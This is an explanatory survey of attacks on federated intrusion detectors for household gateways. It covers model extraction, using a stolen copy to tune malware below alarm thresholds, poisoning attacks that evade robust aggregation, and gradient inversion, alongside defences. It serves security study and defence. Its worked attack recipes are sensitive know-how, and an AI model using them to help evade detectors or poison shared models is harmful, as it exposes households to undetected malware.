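Across 18 models, the attack recovered 99.91 per cent of the settings on average. In one error, it mistook a layer with 965 nodes for one with 963. In 17 of the models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the recordings alone don't show which two. The average depends on the researchers' assumption that the attacker would guess these connections correctly, though they found that a wrong guess did not prevent the attack from recovering later layers.

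Architecture is rarely secret in federated learning, because every participant needs it. TPUXtract matters more for sealed products, where knowing the architecture is the first step towards recovering the weights. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that recovered weights from ARM Cortex-M processors, Nvidia's Jetson boards and an AMD-Xilinx accelerator that stores models in encrypted form.

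The same paper proposes a defence that needs no new hardware. The developer trains several interchangeable versions of each layer, and the device randomly picks one version of each layer for every prediction. Ten layers with two versions each give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations. An attacker who averages many recordings therefore mixes different weights together, which blurs the signal. In its strongest setting, the defence reduced leakage below a standard detection threshold for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model became larger and slower in proportion to the number of versions.

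### Querying the model

An attacker who can only send inputs can train a copy on the answers. Explanations may make this much cheaper, most of all for a linear model, whose weights a single gradient reveals. For

$$f(x)=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d,$$

the output changes with input $j$ at the same rate, $w_j$, everywhere, so

$$\nabla f(x)=(w_1,\dots,w_d).$$

In the earlier gateway example, the score was −1.2 + 0.02 × packets per second + 0.5 × addresses per minute. An attacker who requests the gradient at any point gets 0.02 and 0.5, and can then work out the constant from one ordinary score. The smart plug scored 6, and subtracting 1.2 for its packets and 6 for its addresses leaves −1.2. Without gradients, the attacker would need three scores to solve for the three unknowns, and several hundred for a model with 784 inputs.

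Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this idea to a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, and the gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. Take

$$f(x)=2\max(0,x_1)+3\max(0,x_2).$$

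The gradient is (2, 3) when both inputs are positive and (0, 3) when only $x_1$ is negative. The difference, (2, 0), is the first hidden unit's contribution. An attacker can find each switching point by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different gradients, then use a few of the model's ordinary outputs to work out the signs.

For a network with $h$ hidden units, this takes on the order of $h\log h$ queries, regardless of the number of inputs. With predictions alone, the number of queries must also grow with the number of inputs. The proof applies only to networks of this form whose hidden units have linearly independent weights.

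For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original, and compared them with copies trained on predictions alone:

| Original model | Target for the copy | Queries with predictions only | Queries with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | Exact recovery | 784 | 1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 95% accuracy | 1,000 | 10 |
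| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Successful reconstruction | 10,000 | 100 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75% accuracy | About ten times as many as with gradients | (varies) |

Gradients saved the attacker far fewer queries on VGG11 and ResNet-18, which are deeper image classifiers. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make clearer heatmaps, made practically no difference to the attacker. Counting queries also overstates the advantage of gradients somewhat, because a gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers. An operator who limits only the number of requests may therefore underestimate how much each one reveals.

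Attackers can also learn the model from counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar input that would have received a different decision, such as "this plug would not have raised an alarm if it had contacted fewer addresses". Suppose the gateway raises an alarm when the score exceeds 3. The nearest point with a score of 3 has 0.24 fewer packets per second and 5.99 fewer addresses per minute than the infected plug's traffic. The ratio between these changes is the ratio between the weights, 0.02 to 0.5. From this ratio and the point itself, the attacker can work out the entire boundary between alarm and no alarm.

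This works only if the service returns the exact nearest point and the attacker knows how it measures distance. Attacks on models that are harder to copy still work quite well. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues on a model of the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original in about 93 per cent of cases, though the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Wang and colleagues made such attacks more efficient by requesting the counterfactual of a counterfactual, which gives a point on each side of the boundary.

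Khouna and colleagues reconstructed decision trees and random forests exactly, assuming that the service returns the best counterfactual in the neighbourhood of each input. This is a concern for intrusion detection, where tree models are common. It also weakens defences that look for unusually large numbers of queries, because exact recovery may not need many.

Attributions such as LIME and SHAP gave more mixed results in the same review. One attack copied a logistic regression model for breast cancer data with 100 queries, using attributions to choose each new query. Pixel-by-pixel attributions did not help the same attack copy an image model. Even with raw gradients, an attacker may need many queries. An attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to reach 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 million without them.

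Querying is a poor way to copy the model in the household fleet, because an attacker with malware on a camera sees few verdicts and the gateway's owner doesn't need them. Querying matters more when the model stays on the operator's server and customers can request verdicts and explanations.

### Rehearsing an attack

An attacker with a copy of the model can search privately for ways to evade detection. In the gateway example, the infected plug contacts 12 addresses a minute and scores 6, twice the alarm threshold. With a copy, the malware's author can calculate that contacting 5 addresses a minute would score 2.5 and pass. Finding a passing rate by trial and error on live gateways would set off alarms and might get the plug disconnected. The detector still has some value because the malware now searches for victims at less than half its original speed.

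Sun and colleagues extracted models that included systems for recognising faces, checking that a camera sees a live person, and detecting malware. Each of these systems controls access to something, which gives attackers a reason to practise on a copy. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a method that recovered 18 common models and used the copies to create misleading inputs, which reduced the target models' accuracy by 88.65 per cent on average.

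Attackers don't always need the weights to rehearse an attack. Agyemang and colleagues tested Apple's filter for text messages in Indian English, which classified all 20 unaltered test messages correctly. When they inserted invisible characters between the letters, 13 of the 20 classifications changed. This attack needs no gradients, only a model that the attacker can run repeatedly. Encrypting the weights would not stop it if the phone still let an app run the model. The test was small, and it measured the model's labels rather than where messages ended up in an inbox.

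The result was the same on three copies of the filter, taken from an iPhone image, an iPad image and a test device, as expected from files that were byte-for-byte identical. If every device in a fleet runs the same file, an attack that depends only on the model and works on one device will work on all of them.

### Transfer to devices with different models

Devices may also adapt the shared model to their own data. An attack prepared on one device's model must then transfer, meaning that it must fool a different model. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tested transfer with a single malicious participant. They argue that this setting is more realistic than many poisoning attacks, which assume control of 10 to 25 per cent of devices. For Google's phone keyboard, that would mean controlling the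 devices of more than ten million users.

Their system uses FedProx, a version of federated learning for devices with different data. Each device $k$ trains its own parameters $w$ by minimising

$$F_k(w)=\text{average loss on local data}+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w^t\rVert^2,$$

where $w^t$ is the latest shared model. The second term penalises a device for moving far from that model, and a larger $\mu$ makes the penalty stronger.

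The attacker has only its own data and local model, and doesn't know the victim's parameters. It alters images until its local model misclassifies them, then passes them to other devices. It changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, so the changes are hard to see. The experiments used 10 or 100 devices, 400 training rounds, two network architectures and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The devices held either similar data or data with different mixes of classes.

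These are the results for one architecture, VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with one of the four attack methods:

| Test | Similar data on all devices | Different data on each device |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 94.5% correct | 87.0% correct |
| Altered images, no defence | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Altered images, federated adversarial training | 81.6% | 47.5% |
| Altered images, the researchers' defence | 83.3% | 52.6% |

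The undefended models failed almost completely in every combination of dataset, architecture and attack method. The researchers' defence, which combines adversarial training with a filter that learns to suppress fragile parts of an image, helped a little more than adversarial training alone. But when devices had different data, the defended models still misclassified nearly half the altered CIFAR-10 images and about 70 per cent of the altered SVHN images.

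That success rate was measured on images, whose pixels an attacker can change quite freely. Malware traffic has to keep working after it is altered, so attackers may not reach the same success rate at gateways.

### Do differences among devices help?

Xiong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why attacks transfer between similar devices. If small changes to the parameters cause only small changes in the loss, then for an altered input $x'$ with correct label $y$,

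$$\lvert \ell(w_A;x',y)-\ell(w_V;x',y)\rvert\le \iota\,\lVert w_A-w_V\rVert .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $w_A$ and $w_V$ are the attacker's and victim's parameters, and $\iota$ is a constant. If the two models are close, an input that causes a large loss on one must cause a large loss on the other. The paper then bounds the distance between the models using the difference between their devices' class mixes.

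The argument doesn't rule out an attack transferring between devices with very different data, because a large upper limit allows the two losses to differ but doesn't require it. The printed formula for the difference in classes is also wrong, because it adds signed differences, which always cancel. If the attacker has two classes in equal parts and the victim has them 80 to 20, the differences are +0.3 and −0.3, which sum to zero. The experiments use absolute differences, which give 0.6.

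In those experiments, attack success fell sharply as the distance between models grew. It correlated less strongly with differences in data, with rank correlations a little over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. These results seem hard to reconcile with the near-total failure in the table, where devices also had different data. One possible explanation is that the models in the table were still close together, because every device starts each round from the same shared model and trains for only a few passes.

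FedProx's penalty helps training by keeping local models from drifting apart, but it may also keep them similar enough for attacks to transfer. A smaller penalty weight $\mu$ might make transfer harder, though it could also make the shared model less accurate. The paper doesn't measure this trade-off.

Models trained for different purposes may offer more protection. Apple's filter for Indian English has a second model that sorts messages into categories such as orders and reminders. Invisible characters changed the first model's decision on 13 of 20 messages and the second's on 10, but changed both decisions on only 5. If the models had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 6.5. In this tiny sample, a message that changed one model's decision was no more likely to change the other's. The household detector's separate models for cameras and plugs might have a similar benefit,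 although an attacker interested only in cameras would need only the camera model.

Compression is another source of differences, because small devices often store weights with fewer bits, which rounds them slightly. Xiong and colleagues did not test its effect on transfer, but the gateway example can illustrate it. Suppose rounding changes the weight on addresses from 0.50 to 0.52. Traffic from the plug with 5.9 addresses a minute would score 2.95 on the original model and pass, but 3.07 on the compressed one and raise an alarm. Traffic with 5 addresses a minute would pass on both. An attacker who keeps some margin below the alarm threshold can therefore probably still avoid detection after mild compression. Agyemang and colleagues note that compression doesn't hide the weights either, because rounded numbers are just as readable.

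### The least protected device

When many devices share a model, its secrecy depends on the least protected one. Suppose each of $N$ devices independently has a small chance $p$ of leaking the model. The chance that at least one leaks it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each device has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the model, a fleet of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak, and a fleet of 10,000 is almost certain to have one. These figures assume that devices fail independently, but real devices from the same product line share the same flaws. This may make a leak less likely than the figures suggest when all devices are well protected, but one flawed product line is enough to expose the model.

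Attackers can sometimes copy a current model from an old device. Agyemang and colleagues took six text-filter files from an iPhone X running a version of iOS 16. Four were identical to files on their test device with iOS 26.1, so better protection on new phones would not have kept those models secret. Models shared between companies carry a similar risk. The 18 distinct models that Sun and colleagues extracted from memory were used in 347 apps, so even if one developer protected a model carefully, an attacker could still copy it from someone else's app.

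An attacker could spend a month with a probe and an oscilloscope copying the model in one gateway. That is a lot of work for one device, but the result may apply to every gateway that runs the same model. Replacing the model after a leak helps only if the operator finds the leaking device and stops sending it new versions.

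## How does knowing the updates and the aggregation rule help a poisoner?

An attacker who controls a few gateways can upload any updates, but the aggregation rule determines how far they move the shared model. The attacker may be able to look up that rule, since a provider may publish it to increase transparency and trust, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) note in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The attacker may also want to know what the honest devices are sending, because most protective rules compare each update with the others.

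### Rules that limit a bad update

If five honest gateways send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two malicious gateways each send −10, the plain average is −2.14. The parameter falls sharply even though every honest update would raise it. Even a single malicious device can move a plain average by any amount.

Robust aggregation rules limit this influence. Three of them appear in most experiments:

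- **Median.** For each parameter, the server sorts the values and takes the middle one, which here is 0.9.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, the server removes the β largest and β smallest values and averages the rest. With β = 2, this also gives 0.9.
- **Krum.** The server picks one device's whole update, the one with the closest neighbours. If up to $c$ of $m$ devices may be malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $m-c-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. Here 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

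The two attackers can lower the median and the trimmed mean from 1.0 to 0.9, but no further. Both are 0.9 whether the attackers send −10 or 0.79, so extreme values don't help them.

The trimmed mean gives this protection only if β is at least the number of malicious devices. With β = 1, the server would remove only one of the two updates of −10, giving a result of −1.24. An operator who publishes β therefore tells attackers how many devices they need. A larger β is safer but discards more honest values, and Fang and colleagues note that operators may choose a smaller one to keep the model accurate when nobody is attacking.

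Robust aggregation rules reduce accuracy even without an attack. In the same paper, a neural network trained on MNIST had an error rate of 4 per cent with plain averaging, 6 per cent with the median or trimmed mean, and 11 per cent with Krum.

### What a cutoff tells an attacker

A server could instead drop every update more than a set distance from the median, say 0.5, and average the rest. If two of the seven updates are malicious values of −10, the median is 0.9, so the server keeps values between 0.4 and 1.4. It drops both, and the average is 1.0, the same as it would be without the attack.

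An attacker who knows the range of the honest updates can do better by sending the lowest honest value, 0.8, from both devices. The server keeps all seven updates, and the average falls to 0.94. An attacker who also knows the cutoff can send 0.41 from both devices, just inside the cutoff, and lower the average to 0.83.

Now suppose the honest gateways serve very different households and send 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The operator has to widen the cutoff to 1.0 to avoid excluding unusual homes. The table compares the two fleets.

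| What the attackers know | Similar devices: both send | Resulting average | Varied devices: both send | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither range nor cutoff | −10 | 1.00 | −10 | 0.80 |
| The honest range | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| The honest range and the cutoff | 0.41 | 0.83 | −0.39 | 0.40 |

Even the clumsy attack works when the devices vary. The server drops both updates of −10, but they have already pulled the median down from 1.0 to 0.6. The honest update of 1.8 is now 1.2 from the median, so the server drops it too. With the more careful updates of −0.39, the server also rejects an honest household's update, but it accepts the poisoned ones.

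An attacker who knows the cutoff can lower the average by a further 0.11 among similar devices and 0.20 among varied ones. How much this knowledge helps therefore depends on how varied the devices are as well as on the aggregation rule.

An attacker might be able to work out the cutoff without being told it, because each new shared model shows whether the attacker's last update had an effect. In the first fleet, updates of 0.39 would leave the average at 1.0, and updates of 0.41 would lower it to 0.83. If the honest updates stayed the same, the attacker could find the cutoff in a few rounds of trial and error. Real updates change from round to round, so the estimate would be rougher.

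### Hiding within the honest spread

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known attacks that apply the same idea to every parameter of a model. Neither requires the attacker to know the aggregation rule.

In "A Little Is Enough", by Baruch and colleagues, the attackers calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest updates for each parameter $j$. All of them then send

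$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j .$$

They choose $z$ so that the malicious updates and the honest updates on their far side together form a majority. With $n$ devices, $f$ of them malicious, $z$ is the largest value for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

For example, 20 attackers in a fleet of 100 need 31 honest devices with values below their own to form a majority of 51. If the 80 honest updates follow a normal distribution, 31 of them lie more than about 0.29 standard deviations below the mean. The attackers can therefore send the mean minus 0.29 standard deviations, and the median will land on or near their value. This shift is small for any one parameter, but the attackers apply it to every parameter in every round.

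Min-Max, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, uses distances between whole updates. The attackers start from the honest average $\bar g$ and move in a harmful direction $p$, such as the opposite of the average. They look for the largest step $\gamma$ that satisfies

$$\max_j \lVert \bar g+\gamma p-g_j\rVert \;\le\; \max_{j,k}\lVert g_j-g_k\rVert .$$

The malicious update must be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Among the similar gateways, the largest gap between honest values is 0.4 and the highest honest value is 1.2, so the attackers can go down to 0.8. Among the varied gateways, the largest gap is 1.6, so they can go down to 0.2. These are the values in the middle row of the table.

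Both attacks need an estimate of how much honest updates vary. Attackers who can't see other devices' updates can make this estimate by training honestly on their own devices and using the pooled results as a sample. How well this works depends on how many devices they control and how typical those devices are.

### How much does seeing every update add?

Fang and colleagues tested this with an attack that finds the direction each parameter would move without interference, then pushes it the other way. An attacker with full knowledge sees every device's updates and training data, while one with partial knowledge sees only what the devices it controls would have sent without the attack.

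Against the trimmed mean, an attacker with full knowledge sends values just beyond the lowest or highest honest value for each parameter. An attacker with partial knowledge has to use its own devices to estimate the range of honest values and the direction in which each parameter is changing. It then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean of its own devices' values. In one test, it guessed the direction correctly for 72 per cent of parameters in a fleet of 50 devices and 76 per cent in a fleet of 100.

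The attack on Krum instead exploits the fact that Krum selects an update with close neighbours. The attackers push one malicious update as far as they can while Krum still selects it, and place their other updates beside it. In the fleet of similar gateways, two attackers who both send 0.8 make Krum select 0.8, because three updates now share that value.

The main experiments used 100 devices, 20 of them malicious. These are the error rates on MNIST:

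| Model and rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% |
| Logistic regression, trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |
| Logistic regression, median | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| Neural network, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Neural network, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Neural network, median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

In 13 of the paper's 15 combinations of task and aggregation rule, seeing every update added fewer than ten percentage points to the damage an attacker could do. In one unusual case, it added 29. Attackers who saw only their own devices could usually do most of the damage.

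The advantage of full knowledge also seems to shrink as the attackers control more devices. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, studied ten participants, such as hospitals, who jointly train a search engine on their users' clicks. When they ran the attack on Krum, full knowledge helped with one or two malicious participants, but its advantage narrowed with three or four. Four attackers already have a fair sample of honest updates between them, while a single attacker has only its own.

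In the same study, "A Little Is Enough" did less damage, with one exception, than clicking on irrelevant search results, which requires no knowledge of anyone's updates. The small number of participants may explain this. By the formula above, two attackers among ten should set $z$ to zero, so they would send the average of their own honest updates, and a single attacker would have no spread to measure.

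Wang and Zuccon also found that participants whose users clicked consistently were harder to attack, because their updates varied less. When nobody attacked, Krum and the median made the search results worse. An operator rarely knows whether an attack is under way, so it may have to accept worse results all the time.

### Knowledge helps most when devices differ

In a much broader benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training methods and with both similar and varied data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives the model's accuracy on MNIST, averaged over the defences, when devices sent an update after every training step. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

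| Attack | What the attackers use | Similar data | Varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | Nothing | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Reversed updates | Their own updates | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| A Little Is Enough | Honest updates | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| Min-Max | Honest updates | 87.2% | 27.6% |

The attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates had little room to deviate and did little harm when the data were similar, but they did more harm than the crude attacks when the data varied. The cutoff example shows the same pattern.

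The pattern was not as clear on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all settings, accuracy was 71 per cent without an attack. It fell to 50 per cent with random noise and 54 per cent with reversed updates, but only to 66 per cent with Min-Max and 70 per cent with "A Little Is Enough". The researchers attribute the weak effect of "A Little Is Enough" to a value of $z$ that was too small for this dataset. An attacker could set $z$ by hand but would need trials to find a good value.

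The averages also overstate how well crude attacks work against good rules, because they include defences that random noise can defeat. For an operator who has chosen a good rule, results against that rule matter more. For varied data on MNIST, with updates after every step, average accuracy under attack was 52 per cent with the median, 46 per cent with Krum and 40 per cent with the trimmed mean, all too low for a usable detector.

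### What is the rule itself worth?

Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't know the aggregation rule. These attackers assumed one rule and built their updates to defeat it, while the server used another. The model was logistic regression on MNIST, and the attackers saw only their own devices.

When the server used Krum and the attackers knew it, the error rate rose from 14 to 70 per cent. When they wrongly assumed the trimmed mean, it stayed at 14 per cent. When the server used the trimmed mean, the error rate rose from 12 per cent without an attack to 25 per cent if the attackers knew the rule and 15 per cent if they assumed Krum.

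On these figures, knowing the rule gained the attacker 56 points against Krum and 10 against the trimmed mean, compared with guessing wrong. But an attacker who doesn't know the rule could use a method that doesn't depend on it, so these gaps alone aren't a strong argument for keeping the rule secret.

### Overhearing updates by radio

Many small devices send their updates by radio, which gives a nearby attacker a chance to listen. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, designed an attack around this. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, developed it for networks that combine sensors with nearby computing. The attacker is a device that belongs to the network but has no access to other devices' training data. In each round, it does the following:

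1. It records the updates that neighbouring devices send and receives the shared model from the server.
2. It builds a graph in which each device is a point and each link shows how closely two devices' updates are related.
3. It runs this graph through an autoencoder trained to change the relationships in a way that increases the shared model's errors.
4. It combines the altered graph with the values in the honest updates to produce a malicious update, which must stay within a set distance of the honest ones.
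5. It sends this update to the server, along with a claim about how much data it trained on.

The attacker imitates the relationships to get past a server that looks for unusual updates. The last step can add to the damage when the server weights updates by sample count, as it does in these papers. If the honest devices hold 1,000 samples in total, an attacker who claims another 1,000 gets half the weight.

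The 2025 experiment used five honest devices and two malicious ones over 100 rounds. Under attack, accuracy fluctuated between 50 and 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 and between 50 and 80 per cent on FashionMNIST. In a separate test with three malicious devices, the malicious updates were closer to the shared model than the honest ones, so a check based on that distance would not have identified them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The server in the 2025 paper took a plain weighted average, which a malicious device can disrupt without overhearing anything. Three attackers among eight devices also pull the shared model towards themselves, which reduces their distance from it. Li, Zheng and colleagues report that existing defences failed to detect the earlier version. But the 2025 experiments do not run the same attack with and without the overheard updates, so they can't show how much overhearing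 helped.

If each device encrypts its link to the server with its own key, a neighbour that records the radio signal gets only scrambled data and can't build the graph in step 2. The 2023 paper says cryptography can prevent eavesdropping "to some extent" but cites methods for deciphering encrypted information. Breaking sound modern encryption, however, would be far harder than the poisoning itself. The 2025 paper does not discuss encryption.

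Encryption would help less if every device in the network used the same key, because a malicious member could then decrypt its neighbours' messages. It also wouldn't protect updates from a device that has to read them to pass them on, such as a parent router in the Raspberry Pi network. Secure aggregation could hide the updates from the router, but a server that receives only their sum can't take their median or identify updates that are close to each other without additional techniques.

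Properly encrypted links would therefore leave most attackers knowing only the shared model and their own honest updates. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, this partial knowledge was usually enough to poison the model.

### An attack that needs neither

The attack in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, April 2026) requires even less knowledge. It uses neither the aggregation rule nor any other device's updates, and the malicious devices don't communicate with each other. The researchers have in mind malware that infects many devices and then works on each one alone, because coordinating many devices in every round would be difficult and likely to be noticed.

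The attack rests on the fact that the server must send the shared model to every participant. The changes in that model from round to round show roughly how large a change the server accepts. Each malicious device works as follows:

1. It trains honestly and obtains parameters $\phi$.
2. It records how much each parameter of the shared model changed in recent rounds. Eight rounds are enough.
3. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the changes from their median.
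4. It combines these numbers into a single length, $\mu$, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
5. It moves its parameters by that length towards zero and sends the result:

$$\phi_{\text{bad}}=\phi-\mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}.$$

Suppose a parameter of the shared model recently changed by 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30. The median is 0.10 and the median absolute deviation is 0.02, so step 3 gives 0.18. The unusual change of 0.30 has almost no effect, which keeps the estimate steady when training is erratic. For step 5, take a model with two honest parameters, 3 and 4. Its length is 5, so with $\mu=1$ the device would send 2.4 and 3.2, shrinking both parameters by the same proportion.

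The attack's effect depends heavily on the size of the step. Against FLAME, a defence that filters outlying updates, the attack lowered the MNIST model's accuracy by 79 percentage points with the recommended multiplier of 4. With a multiplier of 100, accuracy fell by only 2 points, presumably because FLAME filtered out the malicious updates, as the cutoff did with −10.

Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with attacks that could use more information. Min-Max could use the honest updates computed by all the malicious devices, and the attack by Fang and colleagues could use both those updates and the aggregation rule. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on MNIST when 20 per cent of devices were malicious.

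| Server's rule | XFED | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | Not run |

The attack that knew the rule did 2 points more damage than XFED against the median, 6 points more against the trimmed mean, and slightly less against Multi-Krum. The results varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10 with the median, the attack that knew the rule was ahead by 8 points, while on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, XFED was ahead by 29.

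Many of the paper's results for the rival attacks on Fashion-MNIST need checking, because they are identical to two decimal places for two different neural networks, which looks like a copying error. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of knowing the aggregation rule, because the attacks differ in the direction and size of their changes. A cleaner test would give XFED the rule and measure the improvement.

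Even so, XFED weakens the case for hiding the rule. In the older experiment, attackers who guessed the rule wrongly achieved nothing against Krum, so secrecy appeared to offer complete protection. An attacker using XFED doesn't need to guess. Hiding the rule would still hinder attacks built for that rule alone, and it may preserve a few points of accuracy on some tasks. But the operator can't hide the information XFED uses without shutting participants out of training.

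Secrecy also harms honest participants. The household that sent 1.8 in the cutoff example would lose its influence on the shared model, perhaps for many rounds. If neither the household nor an auditor knew the rule, they could not find out why or argue that the cutoff was too strict.

### A rule that relies on the server's own data

FLTrust was the most consistent defence in these tests. The server keeps a small set of clean examples, 100 in the XFED experiments, and computes its own update from them in each round. It compares the direction of each device's update with its own and ignores any that point the opposite way. It scales the rest to the length of its own update and gives more weight to those closer to it in direction. A device therefore can't gain influence by sending a larger update, and a group of malicious devices can't shift the standard the server judges them by.

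In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, FLTrust kept average accuracy at 88 per cent on varied MNIST data, compared with 52 per cent for the median in the same setting. It is less clear how FLTrust would do against an attacker who knew about it and planned accordingly, because Mouri and colleagues tested it only with attacks that were not designed for it.

The server also needs a representative set of examples. When Mouri and colleagues increased the share of the server's Purchase-100 examples that came from a single class from 10 to 90 per cent, accuracy without an attack fell from 74 to 60 per cent, and the damage from XFED rose from 9 points to 17. An operator of household gateways would need clean traffic from every type of device it monitors. It could record this traffic in a laboratory, but a home with unusual equipment might look untrustworthy because it differed from the recordings.

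## What do updates and telemetry reveal about particular devices?

A poisoner can do damage without knowing anything about the other gateways, but a burglar or saboteur usually targets one particular home or machine and has to choose which one, then when to act. Updates can inform these choices because each one reflects the data that a single device recorded, as can telemetry, which describes what a device is and what it is doing.

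How much attackers can learn depends on their position:

| Observer | What they see of training | What they see of telemetry | Can they link it to one device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing, if the links are encrypted | The size and timing of encrypted packets; any messages left open to the public | Often, from a location or a hardware address |
| Fellow participant | Its own update and each new shared model | Its own | Rarely |
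| Operator | Every update, unless secure aggregation hides them | Everything the devices report | Yes |

An attacker can move from one row to another by taking over a gateway that combines updates from several devices. Dang and colleagues point out that such gateways are attractive targets.

### Recovering an input from a gradient

The simplest leak occurs in a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias. One unit of such a layer computes $z=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$. During training, the device works out how fast the loss $L$ changes with $z$. If we call this error signal $\delta=\partial L/\partial z$, the chain rule gives

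$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\delta\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_j=\frac{\partial L/\partial w_j}{\partial L/\partial b}.$$

Suppose a gateway trains on a single record with two features, and its update contains weight gradients of 0.6 and 1.0 and a bias gradient of 0.2. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input, (3, 5), which might mean 3 packets per second and 5 addresses per minute. Someone reading the update can do this without knowing the record's label. They don't need the learning rate either, because one training step multiplies all three gradients by it, so it cancels in the division.

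The division fails if the error signal is zero, which happens when a ReLU unit is off. It also returns only the input to that layer, so it exposes raw data only if the layer is the model's first.

### Why normal training blurs the answer

Devices usually train on batches of records. Suppose the batch also contains the record (1, 2), with an error signal of 0.6. Its gradients are 0.6 and 1.2 for the weights and 0.6 for the bias. The batch totals are then 1.2 and 2.2 for the weights and 0.8 for the bias, and dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (1.5, 2.75). This is a weighted mix of the two records and matches neither.

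An observer can sometimes separate the combined records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that do this exactly for batches of up to 200 records, but only when the batch has fewer records than each record has features. This condition is easy to meet with photographs, which have thousands of pixels, but much harder to meet with traffic records that have a few dozen features.

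Several local training steps make records even harder to recover, because the server receives only the total change. A gateway normally trains on many records, and their error signals change as the parameters move. Repeated steps on a single record would not hide it, since each plain gradient step adds a multiple of the same input. If the server receives only a sum over many devices, it also can't tell which device a recovered record came from.

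Many attacks work by trial and error. In this method, called gradient inversion, the attacker starts with random data, computes the update it would produce, and adjusts the data until that update resembles the real one.

### Does gradient inversion work in realistic systems?

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested a gradient inversion attack on devices that trained for up to five passes over CIFAR-100 photographs before sending an update. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. After five passes with batches of 16, the score was 0.53 if the server knew the local training settings and simulated them exactly. It fell to 0.35 if the server simulated the wrong settings, and to 0.13 if it treated the update as a single step. Guo and colleagues judged even the best reconstructions unsatisfactory.

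This is also a rare direct measurement of how much documentation helps an attacker. The operator usually chooses the learning rate and the number of passes, so it already knows them. A document listing these settings would help a thief who stole only the updates.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks under better conditions for the attacker. Each update came from one image and one training step, and the attacker knew the label. Even so, the attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image classifiers, and noise or vague colour from the rest. All three object detectors tested resisted the attack when trained in the usual way. Small design choices made a large difference, though. Two versions of the same network that applied their operations in a different order gave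 opposite results.

These findings are reassuring for cameras that train large image models under an honest operator, but less so for gateways. Guo and colleagues found that reconstruction gets easier with smaller inputs and simpler networks, and intrusion detectors often have both. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply beyond images.

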